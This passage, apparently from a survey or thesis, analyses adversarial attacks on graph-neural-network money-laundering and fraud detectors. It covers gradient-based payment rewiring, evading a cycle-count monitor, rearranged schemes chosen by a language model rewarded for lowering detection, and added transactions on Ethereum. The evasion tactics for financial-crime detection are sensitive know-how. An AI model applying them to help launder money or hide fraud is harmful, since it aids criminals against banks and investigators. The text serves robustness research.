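$$\tanh\big(z_{\text{licit}} - z_{\text{illicit}}\big)$$

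over the illicit payments. The model misses a payment when the difference is positive. This function is steepest where the difference is zero, with a slope of 1, and almost flat at a difference of 3 in either direction, with a slope of about 0.01. The search therefore concentrates on payments that the model could easily judge either way.

An attacker who maximized cross-entropy, the usual training loss, would use many of the allowed changes on payments that the model already misses. The slope of this loss is 0.95 for a payment missed by a margin of 3, but only 0.5 for one on the decision boundary. Geisler and colleagues observed this problem on a citation network, and their alternative losses could double the strength of an attack.

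### Staying within the budget

A gradient step may raise the probabilities until the expected number of rewired payments exceeds the budget $\Delta$. The attack then replaces them with the nearest set of probabilities that respects the budget, a step called projection. If $a_j$ is the value for payment $j$ after the gradient step, the corrected value is

$$p_j = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ a_j - \mu)\big)$$

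If the total is within the budget, $\mu$ is zero. Otherwise, $\mu$ is the number that brings the total down to exactly $\Delta$. With a budget of one rewiring and values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, $\mu$ is 0.25 and the probabilities become 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The candidate with the lowest value drops out, though a later step can bring it back.

After the last step, the attacker samples whole graphs from the probabilities, with each payment either keeping its payee or moving to one new payee. For AMLWorld, Heijmans and colleagues sample 50 graphs with exactly $\Delta$ rewired payments each and keep the one on which the classifier has the lowest PR-AUC. They compare the result with random rewiring, which has the same budget but uses no gradients. It picks payments and recipients with equal probability and also keeps the most damaging of 50 draws.

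### Searching one block at a time

Plain PGD would need a score for every combination of payment and possible recipient. For the whole Small HI graph, that is 5,078,345 × 515,088, or about 2.6 trillion scores. At four bytes each, they would need about 10 terabytes.

PR-BCD considers only a block of payments at a time, with a limited set of candidate recipients for each. Once at least half of the payments in the block have a probability above zero, it discards the half with the lowest probabilities and samples new payments and candidates to replace them. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing payments and refines the last block. Memory use therefore depends on block size instead of graph size, but the search may never consider the best rewiring. Geisler and colleagues found that block size made little difference on small graphs and more on large ones.

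The main AMLWorld experiment hardly needs this method, because the roughly ten million permitted rewirings on Small HI fit into a single block and Heijmans and colleagues never resample. When they let the attacker move any payment to any account, they use blocks of 400,000 payments with 512 candidates per payment, or about 205 million scores per block.

### A penalty for changing short cycles

A bank could monitor summary statistics of its transaction graph and investigate sudden changes. Heijmans and colleagues therefore designed an optional penalty on changes in the number of two-payment and three-payment cycles, in which money passes through one or two other accounts before returning to the account it left.

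The product $B_{\text{src}}B_{\text{dst}}^{\top}$ gives the number of payments from each account to each other account. To count cycles without counting parallel payments repeatedly, Heijmans and colleagues cap each entry at 1. Call the capped matrix $S$ before the attack and $\tilde S$ after it. The diagonal of $S^2$ counts the two-step routes that lead from an account back to itself. The sum of that diagonal, written $\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)$, counts every two-payment cycle twice, once from each account, so half of it is the number of cycles. For three payments, the divisor is three. With $n$ accounts, the penalty is

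$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{1}{2n}\left[\left(\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)-\mathrm{Tr}(\tilde S^2)}{2}\right)^{2} + \left(\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S^3)-\mathrm{Tr}(\tilde S^3)}{3}\right)^{2}\right]$$

During the search, a smooth function replaces the cap. The method stops at cycles of three payments because longer routes can revisit accounts before returning to the start. For example, A to B to A to B to A returns to A in four steps but is not a four-payment cycle.

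A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the damage. In tests by Heijmans and colleagues on artificial patterns, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.05 removed most of the change in cycle counts, while the model's average PR-AUC under attack rose only from 79.5% to 80.4%. Higher weights weakened the attack considerably but hardly reduced the change in cycle counts further.

Hiding from this monitor therefore placed almost no constraint on the attack, mainly because the monitor is weak. The penalty compares totals, so an attacker can break a cycle in one place and create another elsewhere without being penalized.

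### Damage to the detection of artificial patterns

The pattern test uses artificial graphs, each with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. A Multi-GIN with six rounds of message passing predicts which of eleven patterns, if any, each account belongs to. The patterns include cycles of two to six payments, fan-ins, scatter-gathers and bicliques (every account in one group pays every account in another). The training and test graphs are separate. Heijmans and colleagues trained three models and attacked each one three times.

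Without an attack, the classifier's PR-AUC averaged 99% across the eleven patterns (macro PR-AUC). This average fell to about 80% after the attacker rewired 10% of all payments. Randomly rewiring the same number of payments lowered PR-AUC less for almost every pattern.

The losses varied widely by pattern. PR-AUC for cycles of five and six payments fell from nearly 100% to below 60% (below 65% in the thesis). It fell much less for scatter-gathers and bicliques, and barely changed for fan-outs. Long cycles also showed the largest gap between the learned attack and random rewiring. An attacker can break a six-payment cycle at any of six points, and redirecting a single payment can close a new one.

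In these graphs, 68% of accounts lie on a five-payment cycle and 77% on a six-payment cycle. Heijmans and colleagues report PR-AUC for the less common class, the accounts not on such a cycle. A random ranking would score about 32% for five-payment cycles and 23% for six-payment cycles, so a model that scores near 60% has lost much, but not all, of its ability to pick out these accounts.

Part of the measured loss may come from outdated labels. Heijmans and colleagues measure damage against the labels of the original graph, although the attack alters the structure those labels describe. If a redirected payment puts an account on a six-payment cycle for the first time and the model detects the cycle, that correct prediction is counted as an error. The same happens if the attack destroys a cycle and the model no longer detects it. The fall from 99% to 80% therefore combines real errors with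 correct predictions about the altered graph, in unknown proportions. AMLWorld is less affected because its labels depend on where the money came from, not on the shape of the graph.

### Damage to the detection of laundering

In the main AMLWorld experiment, the attacker rewires only illicit payments, and only among the accounts that Heijmans and colleagues treat as criminal. The budget, which limits the number of rewirings, ranges from 1% to 50% of the illicit payments in the test period. A 10% budget allows 161 rewirings on Small HI and 80 on Small LI.

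Heijmans and colleagues report the loss relative to each model's PR-AUC on unchanged data, so a loss of one fifth would take a model from 0.50 to 0.40. For Multi-GIN, the loss stayed below 5% on both datasets at budgets of up to 5%. It grew with the budget, reaching up to one fifth when the attack moved half of the illicit payments. Random rewiring caused much smaller losses, although the learned attack was consistently more damaging only at budgets of 2% or more. Fine-tuning the model on examples of the attack reduced the loss at the 50% budget to about what random rewiring caused in the original model.

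Learned rewiring does more damage than random rewiring, even though both move the same number of payments among the same accounts. The extra damage therefore has to come from the choice of payments and recipients. A launderer who moved payments without knowing the model's weaknesses would probably gain much less than in the worst case.

Multi-PNA gave a more puzzling result. These are the losses at the 50% budget:

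| Dataset | Learned attack | Random rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Small HI | about 3% | 2% |
| Small LI | about 24% | 4% |

PNA looks almost immune on Small HI but more vulnerable than Multi-GIN on Small LI, so neither way of combining messages is clearly safer. Heijmans and colleagues do not explain the difference. Approximating the minimum and maximum may contribute, because the gradients then describe a slightly different model from the one under attack. This could misdirect the search and make PNA look more robust than it is on Small HI. However, the approximation did not prevent a strong attack on Small LI, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

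PR-AUC is also a poor measure of what an individual launderer would gain, because it summarises the ranking of all payments in the test period. The attacker may spread the budget over all schemes or concentrate it on a few. A 5% budget on Small HI allows 80 rewirings, which could cover every payment in eleven fan-ins of seven payments each. If all eleven schemes disappeared from the alerts, PR-AUC might still fall only slightly. Scheme recall would reveal such a case, but Heijmans and colleagues do not report it.

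### Two meanings of a 10% budget

Heijmans and colleagues also tested an attacker who can redirect any payment in the test period to any account. At a 10% budget, PR-AUC fell by 39% to 70% across four AMLWorld datasets (the two small sets and two medium ones). These drops are much larger than the earlier ones, but the budget is now a share of all payments. On Small HI, the test period contains 17% of 5,078,345 payments, or about 863,000, so a 10% budget is about 86,000 payments instead of 161, more than 500 times as many. On Small LI, where illicit payments are rarer, the budget is almost 1,500 times as large.

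| | Launderer's payments only | Any payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that may move | Illicit | All |
| Possible new recipients | Accounts with an illicit payment | All accounts |
| 10% budget on Small HI | 161 payments | about 86,000 payments |
| 10% budget on Small LI | 80 payments | about 118,000 payments |
| Largest budget tested | 50% | 10% |
| Loss of PR-AUC at that budget, learned attack | up to about 20% with Multi-GIN | 39% to 70% |
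| Loss at that budget, random rewiring | much smaller | 19% to 64% |

The budgets in the two experiments do not overlap. The smallest budget in the unrestricted test is 0.5% of all payments, or about 4,300 payments on Small HI, while the largest in the restricted test is about 800.

Random rewiring accounts for much of the damage in the unrestricted test. On its own it reduced PR-AUC by 19% to 64%, and on the medium datasets it came within six percentage points of the learned attack. A random 10% of the payments in Small HI's test period includes about 161 illicit payments, the same number that the launderer moves in the restricted test, and about 86,000 licit ones. Most of the damage beyond that seen in the restricted test therefore probably comes from changing the payments around ordinary accounts, which can cause false alarms as well as hide laundering.

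No launderer could redirect tens of thousands of other people's payments, and Heijmans and colleagues call this threat model implausible. The test is closer to a check on badly corrupted data, such as a fault that assigns payments to the wrong recipients. The restricted experiment is much more relevant to laundering, and its percentages are not comparable with those from this test when evaluating models or defences.

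### Limits of the worst case

The restricted attacker still has full knowledge of the model and the data, including which accounts will take part in laundering for the first time during the test period. Geisler and colleagues justify such assumptions partly because an attack with full knowledge can also test whether a defence works.

Heijmans and colleagues describe their setting as "an upper bound on vulnerability", which is true of the attacker's knowledge but not of the attack as a whole. The search may miss the worst rewirings, and it does not directly target the reported measure, PR-AUC. It lowers the scores of illicit payments, but PR-AUC depends equally on the scores of licit ones, which the attacker takes into account only when choosing among the 50 final graphs. Most importantly, the attacker can make only one kind of edit. A launderer who knows less about the model but can open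 accounts, add payments or change amounts might do more damage.

The AMLWorld figures also come from only one trained model per combination of architecture and dataset. Heijmans and colleagues repeated the attack three times, so their error bands show how much the search varies, but not how much two models trained in the same way would differ. Ngo and colleagues, who averaged over five data splits and three training runs per split, found that the training of the attacked model and the choice of targets could completely distort comparisons between attacks. With only 802 illicit payments in Small LI's test period, the difference between 3% and 24% for Multi-PNA could be partly due to chance in training. The pattern test is stronger in this respect because it used three trained models.

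Because the experiment keeps payment amounts and times fixed, it could make the attack look either stronger or weaker than a real one. Some of the rewirings would be impossible if accounts could only spend money they have, so the attack might do less damage under that rule. But a real launderer could also delay a payment, split it or change its amount, which the experiment doesn't allow. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

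Heijmans and colleagues suggest comparing attacks on structure, on payment features and on both. A combined attack could, for example, alternate between the two kinds of gradient step. The incidence matrix could also represent other edits, such as replacing a payer by moving the −1 in a column, or adding an account as a new row. Each extension gives the attacker more control than the last experiment did, and Heijmans and colleagues leave open how realistic that would be.

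The AMLWorld attack does not use the cycle penalty, so its only safeguard against conspicuous changes is the limits on which payments can move and where. It could still move many payments to the same account, creating a hub that an investigator would notice at once. Adding the penalty would probably not help much, because so few payments move that the number of cycles may hardly change.

A monitor that scores individual payments would be harder to evade. Jo and colleagues trained a model to score how likely each edge in a graph is to come from an attack. In tests with five attack methods, it identified attack edges better than eleven alternatives in 23 of 28 cases. Heijmans proposes replacing the cycle counts with a learned score of this kind. The model would first need to be adapted to transaction graphs, because it would have to score each payment separately when there are several between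 the same two accounts.

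## Rearranged laundering schemes, by fixed rules and by learned search

A launderer who doesn't know a model's weights can't follow its gradients. Two experiments on AMLWorld come closer to that situation, and both go beyond rewiring by adding or removing payments. Clark placed edits at random within laundering schemes. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to choose edits, using a detector's scores as feedback.

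### Random edits

Clark trained two MEGA-GNN models on the unaltered Small HI data, one with GIN-style message aggregation and one with PNA-style, and did not change them afterward. Clark edited only the test data, a fifth of the whole. Within each connected cluster of illicit payments, a program applied one kind of edit to a chosen share of the payments or accounts. The program either routed payments through new intermediaries (turning each payment into two), merged accounts that pay each other, or split accounts by copying them along with their connections. It did not merge accounts in clusters that had only two.

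In a combined test, Clark routed 60% of the illicit payments through intermediaries and then copied 40% of the accounts next to a changed payment. A single payment can then become a small scatter-gather pattern, with money passing through both the intermediary and its copy.

In Altman and colleagues' AMLWorld, one launderer controls all the accounts in a standard pattern, so Clark's assumption of full control holds there. The assumption doesn't hold for a criminal's payments to staff, because the launderer can't merge or copy an employee's account.

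Clark ran each single edit at four strengths, from 20% to 80%, with six random placements at each strength. Six placements of the combined edit brought the total to 78 altered datasets. These are the average F1 scores on the original data, at the 80% settings and in the combined test, in percent:

| Test data | GIN | PNA |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.3 | 76.4 |
| Intermediaries | 57.8 | 64.2 |
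| Merging | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Splitting | 79.2 | 76.8 |
| Intermediaries, then splitting | 56.5 | 62.1 |

On these scores, merging does the most damage and splitting even helps GIN. Clark suggests that merging destroys information, while splitting preserves it and gives accounts more neighbours. The choice of placement made little difference, with standard deviations below one percentage point at these settings. Chance in training could have affected the results more, because Clark trained only one model of each type.

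### Recounting the payments that the models caught

F1 is hard to compare across these datasets because each contains a different number of illicit payments. Clark also reports precision, recall and the change in the number of illicit payments, which is enough to work out how many of them each model caught.

Take 1,000 illicit payments in the unaltered test data. GIN's recall is 71.4%, so it catches about 714 of them. Intermediaries at the 80% setting turn the 1,000 payments into about 1,800. GIN's recall on those is only 45.4%, but that still comes to about 817 payments, more than before. Its precision of 79.4% implies about 213 false alarms alongside them. The same calculation for the other edits gives:

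| Test data | Illicit payments | Caught by GIN | Missed by GIN | False alarms by GIN | Caught by PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1,000 | 714 | 286 | 234 | 700 |
| Intermediaries | 1,800 | 817 | 983 | 213 | 908 |
| Merging | 485 | 229 | 256 | 214 | 234 |
| Splitting | 2,815 | 1,998 | 817 | 231 | 1,841 |
| Intermediaries, then splitting | 2,592 | 1,108 | 1,484 | 219 | 1,223 |

GIN's false alarms barely change, because the edits leave licit payments alone. Precision therefore depends mostly on how many illicit payments there are to catch. Suppose GIN had kept its original recall and its 234 false alarms when splitting raised the number of illicit payments to 2,815. It would have caught about 2,010 of them, so that

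$$\text{precision} = \frac{2010}{2010 + 234} = 89.6\%, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.896 \times 0.714}{0.896 + 0.714} = 79.5\%$$

Clark measured 79.2%. GIN's apparent gain comes entirely from the larger number of illicit payments, and it is no better at detecting them. PNA's F1 rose slightly even though its recall fell from 70.0% to 65.4%.

If GIN's recall and false alarms had stayed the same, intermediaries would have raised its F1 to 77.5% and merging would have lowered it to 65.0%. The measured scores are lower than these by about 20 points for intermediaries and 16 for merging. After accounting for the number of payments, intermediaries therefore do more damage than merging, even though merging has the lower raw score.

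The drop in recall after merging may be due entirely to which payments disappeared, with GIN classifying every remaining payment as before. Merging removed 515 of the 1,000 illicit payments. The number GIN caught fell by 485, and the number it missed fell by 30. This explanation is plausible because merging at the 80% setting affected only 18% of the clusters but removed more than half of the illicit payments, so most of the removed payments must have come from large clusters. Similar models tested by Egressy and colleagues caught most payments in fan-ins and scatter-gathers but very few lone ones. A launderer who merges accounts leaves fewer payments to flag but also gives up part of the layering.

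The effect of intermediaries is harder to determine. At the 80% setting, 200 of the 1,000 original payments stay as they were, and each of the other 800 becomes a pair. If GIN still detects 71% of the 200, or about 143, its other 674 detections are spread over 1,600 payments. Those detections could cover as few as 337 of the 800 rerouted transfers, if GIN always detects both payments of a pair or neither, or as many as 674, if it never detects more than one. On the unaltered data, it would have detected about 571 of those 800. So the intermediaries may have hidden many transfers, or they may have made more of them detectable by giving GIN two payments to classify instead of one.

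For the combined edit, part of the drop in recall again comes from how payments are counted. Splitting makes copies of payments next to the intermediaries, which GIN already often misses, so those payments make up a larger share of the total. If GIN caught the copies as often as it catches other payments through intermediaries, its recall would fall from 50% with intermediaries alone to about 48%, but it fell to 43%. This supports Clark's conclusion that splitting does harm when it follows another edit, though the effect is smaller than the difference in raw scores.

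Scheme recall would have answered most of these questions. Suppose a model flags five of the seven payments in a fan-in, then six of fourteen after the launderer adds an intermediary to every payment. Payment recall drops from 71% to 43%, but investigators still get six alerts about the scheme. Payment recall across all schemes could also be 43% if the model flagged all fourteen payments in some schemes and none in others, but then the launderers behind the unflagged schemes would have succeeded. The published totals are compatible with either outcome.

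Scheme recall could be calculated from existing data. The AMLWorld simulator records which pattern each planted payment belongs to, and Clark's program had already grouped the payments into clusters. The recorded patterns would be the better unit, because the clustering merges two schemes that share an account. Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026), in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling*, also look beyond single payments. They define a measure of how well a detector exposes laundering patterns, for a method that needs no labelled examples.

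### Edits guided by a detector

Clark's edits are random, so we can infer little from the results about a launderer who learns from failed attempts. Chen and colleagues built a simulated launderer that does learn, to generate difficult schemes for their TransXion benchmark. The simulated launderer can insert intermediaries, merge accounts that behave alike, split accounts, and change the amounts and times of payments.

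A language model chooses the edits. It receives a laundering scheme and proposes one change at a time, up to a limit. According to the description that Chen and colleagues published with their code, a program checks every edit and undoes it if it is invalid. A separate detector, called the monitor, then scores the graph before and after the edit. The score $S$ is a weighted sum of F1, average precision (AP) and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The reward for an edit is

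$$R = R_{\text{validity}} + \lambda\,\big(S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}\big)$$

where $R_{\text{validity}}$ penalises malformed edits and $\lambda$ sets the importance of reducing detection.

The language model makes several attempts at each scheme, and training compares their rewards. Suppose four attempts receive total rewards of 2, 5, 8 and 5. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.12, so the standardised rewards are −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. Training makes the choices in the third attempt more likely and those in the first less likely. Training does not pass gradients through the monitor, so the method works with any detector that produces scores, including fixed rules and decision trees.

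This feedback is still far better than a real launderer would get. Calculating F1, AP or AUC requires the correct label of every payment in the graph, and the monitor reports even slight improvements immediately. A real launderer might learn only that a bank has frozen an account or asked a question, perhaps weeks later. The method also gives the launderer little reason to limit the edits. In the default settings of the code that Chen and colleagues released, reducing detection has a weight of 10 and the edit budget a weight of 0.1.

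For the TransXion dataset, another program places each altered scheme among simulated customers. The dataset covers a year, with 47,526 accounts and about 3 million payments, of which 4,641 are illicit. Customers have profiles that influence how often, how much and at what times of day they pay. The program uses this activity to match them to roles in a scheme. It keeps every connection between payer and payee and the order of the payments. If it can't meet all these conditions, it discards the whole scheme.

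Detectors do much worse on TransXion than on AMLWorld. Chen and colleagues report that Multi-GIN's AP is 0.638 on AMLWorld but 0.288 on TransXion, and Multi-PNA's is 0.631 on AMLWorld but 0.351 on TransXion. The two datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the edits, so Chen and colleagues also applied their edits to AMLWorld and kept the rest of the graph the same. One version used edits the language model chose before it was trained against a monitor, and another used edits it chose after that training. They tested Multi-GIN and XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted decision trees that uses only each payment's own details.

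| AMLWorld version | Multi-GIN AP | Multi-GIN F1 | XGBoost AP | XGBoost F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.376 | 0.405 |
| Language model alone | 0.538 | 0.574 | 0.401 | 0.457 |
| Language model trained against a monitor | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.328 | 0.385 |

For Multi-GIN, the untrained language model lowers AP from 0.638 to 0.512, about four fifths of the total loss. Training against the monitor lowers AP by only another 0.026. Chen and colleagues give a single figure for each version and don't indicate how much it would vary between training runs, so the 0.026 difference could be due to chance, though the larger fall is less likely to be.

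They also don't say whether they trained new detectors on each altered version. If they kept the original ones, the experiment measures evasion, as Clark's does. If they trained new ones, the result would be more worrying for banks, since the altered schemes would be hard to detect even for a model trained on similar examples.

### Why the edits helped XGBoost

The untrained language model's edits made laundering easier for XGBoost to detect, as measured by AP and F1. Chen and colleagues conclude that unguided edits can hurt one type of detector and help another. This is plausible because a new intermediary can disrupt the pattern that a GNN detects, but it only gives XGBoost two more payments to classify, each with its own amount, time, currency and format. If those details are typical of laundering in the training data, XGBoost may flag both payments.

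Another possible explanation is the counting effect in Clark's results. XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.948 while its AP rose. AUC measures how often the detector ranks an illicit payment above a licit one, so it doesn't depend on how many illicit payments there are, but AP does. A detector that flags 600 illicit payments and 900 licit ones has a precision of 40%. If the number of illicit payments doubles and the detector works just as well, it will flag 1,200 illicit payments and the same 900 licit ones, for a precision of 57%. Intermediaries and splits add illicit payments, so they could raise AP even as the ranking gets slightly worse.

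Chen and colleagues don't report the number of illicit payments in each altered version, so the recount can't be repeated for their experiment. If the number rose, the increase would also have raised Multi-GIN's AP, and the edits would have harmed its detection more than the table suggests.

### Transfer between detectors

Chen and colleagues also used a tree-based detector as the monitor, then tested the altered schemes on Multi-GIN. AP fell to 0.430, 33% lower than on the original data, and F1 fell to 0.481. Although the simulated launderer had received no feedback from a GNN, its edits lowered Multi-GIN's AP more than GNN-guided edits did, which lowered it by 20%.

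This is surprising, because a search guided by a similar model should in principle be at least as effective. The GNN-guided search evidently didn't find the most damaging edits available. The tree-based monitor may have given clearer feedback, or that version may contain more edits. One result for each version isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Evasion also transferred from the GNN to XGBoost: the trained edits in the table, which used a GNN as the monitor, lowered XGBoost's AP by 13%. One likely reason is that both detectors use the same details of each payment. A change in amount or time that makes a payment look ordinary to XGBoost's decision trees also changes the message the GNN computes from that payment.

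Keeping a model's weights secret therefore offers a bank limited protection. A launderer could practise on a different model that performs the same task, even one of a different type.

However, the substitute in this experiment was trained on the same AMLWorld data as the target, with correct labels, and the simulated launderer could test its edits on the same transaction graph. A real launderer would struggle to get this access and would have to build a substitute from public or simulated data, which may differ greatly from a bank's customers and payments. Chen and colleagues didn't test transfer between datasets, so it is unclear how much protection a bank gets from keeping its data private.

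Östman and colleagues are more optimistic about variety among detectors. When discussing whether criminals could misuse their simulator, they argue that anticipating detection systems becomes "increasingly infeasible" as these systems grow more diverse and adaptive. The transfer results are evidence against this if detectors differ only in the type of model, but they are much less informative about banks that also differ in their customers, products and identity checks. Östman and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't model these differences, so it can't be used to test the argument either.

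### Templates and the appearance of robustness

Chen and colleagues developed TransXion because they believe existing benchmarks overstate robustness. Most simulators create laundering from templates, which are predefined shapes such as fan-ins and cycles. A model can score well by learning those shapes and then fail on laundering that doesn't follow them.

SAML-D, another synthetic dataset, has 17 types of suspicious behaviour, more than twice as many patterns as AMLWorld. The GNNs that Chen and colleagues tested on it still reached an AP of 0.97 or higher. The two tree-based detectors, which ignored the graph, had F1 scores below 0.27, so nearly all the useful information was in the connections between accounts. One would expect these results if the GNNs had learned the templates, but the results don't prove that the GNNs would fail on different schemes.

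AMLWorld is a less extreme case. Its eight standard patterns come from an earlier simulator, AMLSim, and one is deliberately loose, requiring only a chain of payments through accounts the launderer controls, without a return to the start. AMLWorld also includes laundering that follows none of these patterns, so a model that detects only the standard patterns scores lower, but this weakness is not visible in an overall score.

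A template also doesn't have to produce identical copies. *BlazingAML* (Talati, 2026) describes laundering patterns as fuzzy, meaning that the number of intermediaries and the order of payments can vary within the same basic shape. A detector that allows for such variation should still recognise a scatter-gather if the launderer uses ten intermediaries instead of four. It may not recognise one where every route passes through two accounts in succession, because that changes the shape. Clark's results fit this distinction, since splitting hardly affected GIN's recall while adding intermediaries reduced it considerably.

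The strongest evidence for Chen and colleagues' view is their controlled test, in which AP on AMLWorld fell by between 16% and 33% after the edits. A score on the original data therefore overstates how well Multi-GIN would detect rearranged schemes. But the test doesn't show that templates caused the drop. A model trained on more varied schemes might lose just as much AP when a launderer searches for its weaknesses. Checking this would require applying the same edits to data with and without templates and comparing the drops in AP, but Chen and colleagues report the test only for AMLWorld.

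### Earlier simulations of adaptive launderers

Simulated data can also contain unintended clues. In *Simulating and Classifying Behavior in Adversarial Environments Based on Action-State Traces*, Borrajo, Veloso and Shah (2020) simulated bank customers who plan how to reach their goals and change their plans when something unexpected happens. Criminal customers mix laundering with ordinary activities such as paying bills. The bank sees only part of what they do, and a withdrawal of laundered cash looks like any other withdrawal. A classifier compares each new customer's history with those of ten known launderers and ten ordinary customers, then assigns the label of the closest match.

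The classifier was right every time in most of the tests, partly because only criminals founded companies, withdrew money or used digital currency, which Borrajo and colleagues hadn't intended. When they hid all information about companies, the accuracy of a version that compared only the types of action fell from 100% to 85%, and it fell to 65% when they also hid withdrawals and digital currency. A version that compared actions and circumstances in more detail stayed at 100%, so not every version depended on these clues.

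They also tested the classifier on a laundering method it had not seen in training. After training on launderers who deposited cash, it correctly classified all 20 customers in a test where the launderers used digital money instead. It needed 8.3 observations on average to reach its final answer, compared with 2.75 when the training data included both methods. A decision tree was also always right but needed about 51 observations. The extra observations would give a launderer more time to move the money.

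This result suggests that a model trained on a few known methods can sometimes detect a new one. But the test included only 20 customers, and some of the unintended differences between criminals and ordinary customers may have remained. The launderers also changed only how they placed the money, and they adapted their plans to their own goals and circumstances, not to what the classifier had detected.

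In *AMLNet*, Huda, Foo and colleagues (2025) have human experts study the detector's results and alerts, then adjust the rules that the simulated launderers follow. The experts repeat this until the data match chosen targets, which include detection rates and the distribution of amounts. The aim is a realistic dataset, whereas Chen and colleagues' launderer looks for whatever the monitor fails to detect. Huda and colleagues' detector has an F1 score of 0.90 on their own test data, with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.97. As with SAML-D, this high score may partly reflect how regular the simulated laundering is.

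A low score isn't evidence of realism either. In TransXion, the monitor steered the language model toward schemes that are hard to detect, so some of the difficulty is deliberate. Real launderers might prefer cheaper or faster routes that are easier to detect. The main comparison also withholds the customer profiles from detectors, although the benchmark is meant to make those profiles useful. When Chen and colleagues added them, Multi-GIN's AP rose from 0.288 to 0.317 and Multi-PNA's from 0.351 to 0.375. Most of the gap to AMLWorld remains, and it could come from the rearranged schemes, the simulated customers or both.

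## Evasion by adding new accounts and payments

Rewiring, merging and splitting suit a launderer who can still decide how to carry out a scheme. Once a payment is on a blockchain, nobody can redirect, shrink or delete it, so someone whose account already looks suspicious can only make more payments or create new accounts that make payments of their own. Bank customers mostly can't change settled payments either, but blockchain users can add accounts and payments more easily. Anyone can create an Ethereum account in seconds without an identity check and send money from it to any other account.

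Additions can still change the score of an old account, because they alter its totals and averages and give it new neighbours.

Researchers have studied such attacks mostly on data labeled for fraud and phishing rather than laundering. A detector could find every account on a blockchain that collects money from phishing victims and still miss the accounts that launder it. Experiments on fraud show how GNNs respond to added accounts and payments, but their success rates don't estimate how often a launderer would succeed.

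### Early tests on Ethereum

Early work on Ethereum changed the numbers a detector takes as input. *Detecting Malicious Accounts showing Adversarial Behavior in Permissionless Blockchains* (2021) used CTGan, a generative neural network, to produce artificial feature lists for malicious accounts. CTGan needs at least ten real examples to learn from.

*Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024) tested much cruder changes on three classifiers that ignore the graph: a single decision tree, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), and a method that labels each transaction according to the most similar known examples. On a dataset of 23,472 transactions, 7,483 of them phishing, moving the timestamps forward by a day cut the random forest's recall for phishing from nearly 100% to 86%. Raising the amounts by a fixed percentage cut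 recall to about 2%, and the random forest flagged only 119 transactions in total.

In a second dataset, simple rules that altered the addresses and amounts of phishing transactions cut the share that the random forest recognised from 96% to 1%. A gradient method that nudges each feature in the most damaging direction lowered it only to 48%. This smaller drop makes sense because a forest's score changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and because the gradient method left the addresses unchanged.

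Another test replaced the addresses with unfamiliar ones. None of the three classifiers detected any phishing or scam transactions, but all kept an accuracy of 80%, roughly the share of harmless transactions in the data.

A real fraudster could make few of these edits, because they can send a different amount in future but can't change one already recorded. One of the edited features was the total computation used by a block's transactions up to and including the given one, which depends mostly on other people's transactions. The results show that these classifiers are very sensitive to their inputs, but they are weak evidence of how often real phishing could escape detection.

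### Payments that produce the right features

Frankart and colleagues let the attacker change the graph only through valid transactions. The attacker uses the model's gradients to choose which transactions to create. The researchers attacked seven GNN architectures using their dataset, ETHFRAUD-30K, which contains 633,244 real Ethereum transactions among 30,231 addresses.

The attacker can't set the features directly, so the basic idea is to work out what each possible payment would do to them, then use the gradient to estimate what those changes would do to the score. If $T$ is the existing transaction record, $\phi$ the program that computes the features, and $p$ a possible new payment, the estimated change is

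$$\Delta s \;\approx\; \nabla_x s_\theta(x)^{\top}\,\big(\phi(T \cup \{p\}) - \phi(T)\big), \qquad x = \phi(T)$$

A toy detector scores each account on two features, the number of payments it has made and their average amount, and flags the account if its score is above zero. The score rises by 0.2 for each unit of average amount and falls by 0.1 for each payment. An account that has made two payments of 10 units each has a score of 1.2. Another payment of 10 would leave the average unchanged and lower the score by 0.1. A payment of 1 would instead lower the score by 0.7, because it would also reduce the average from 10 to 7.

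| Payments of 1 unit added | Average amount | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4.6 | −0.18 |

Three small payments are enough here, though each one helps less than the last because the average is already lower. In a trained GNN, the gradient changes after every payment, and each new payment also sends a new message to the account at the other end. The estimate is therefore only approximate, and the attacker has to score the altered graph again to see whether a payment worked.

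### A ring of accounts

An alert on one account in a ring could expose the others, so Frankart and colleagues weight the attacker's objective by probability. This directs the search toward the accounts that prevent the whole ring from escaping detection.

A simple way to do this is to weight each account by its share of the ring's total fraud probability. Suppose a detector gives three accounts probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The total is 1.6, so the weights are about 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. Lowering the first account's probability by 0.1 then counts nine times as much towards the attacker's goal as lowering the third's by the same amount. With equal weights, the attacker might use payments to disguise an account that already has a low fraud probability.

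The rewiring attack by Heijmans and colleagues instead focuses on borderline payments, which suits an attacker who can accept the detector catching the most obvious ones. For a laundering ring, the most obvious account may be the only one that matters, so a probability-weighted attack is closer to testing scheme recall.

The weighting could also waste the attacker's effort. If no affordable set of payments can hide the most suspicious account, the attacker would do better to abandon it and protect the rest, provided an investigator couldn't follow the money from that account to the others.

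### Success rates and fees

The attack by Frankart and colleagues succeeded 78.4% of the time against GATv2, a GNN that uses attention to weight each neighbour, with only two or three added transactions. It succeeded 14.8% of the time against GraphSAGE, which was designed to work from a sample of each node's neighbours. GraphSAGE also detected fraud well without an attack, with an F1 score of 0.905. Frankart and colleagues call this combination Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model they tested improved on either detection or robustness without doing worse on the other.

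Addresses in the dataset average 21 transactions, so adding two or three is a small change. This budget is a fixed number of transactions, whereas Heijmans and colleagues set theirs as a share of payments, which grows with the data. The number of payments an attacker needs to hide an account does not depend on the size of the graph.

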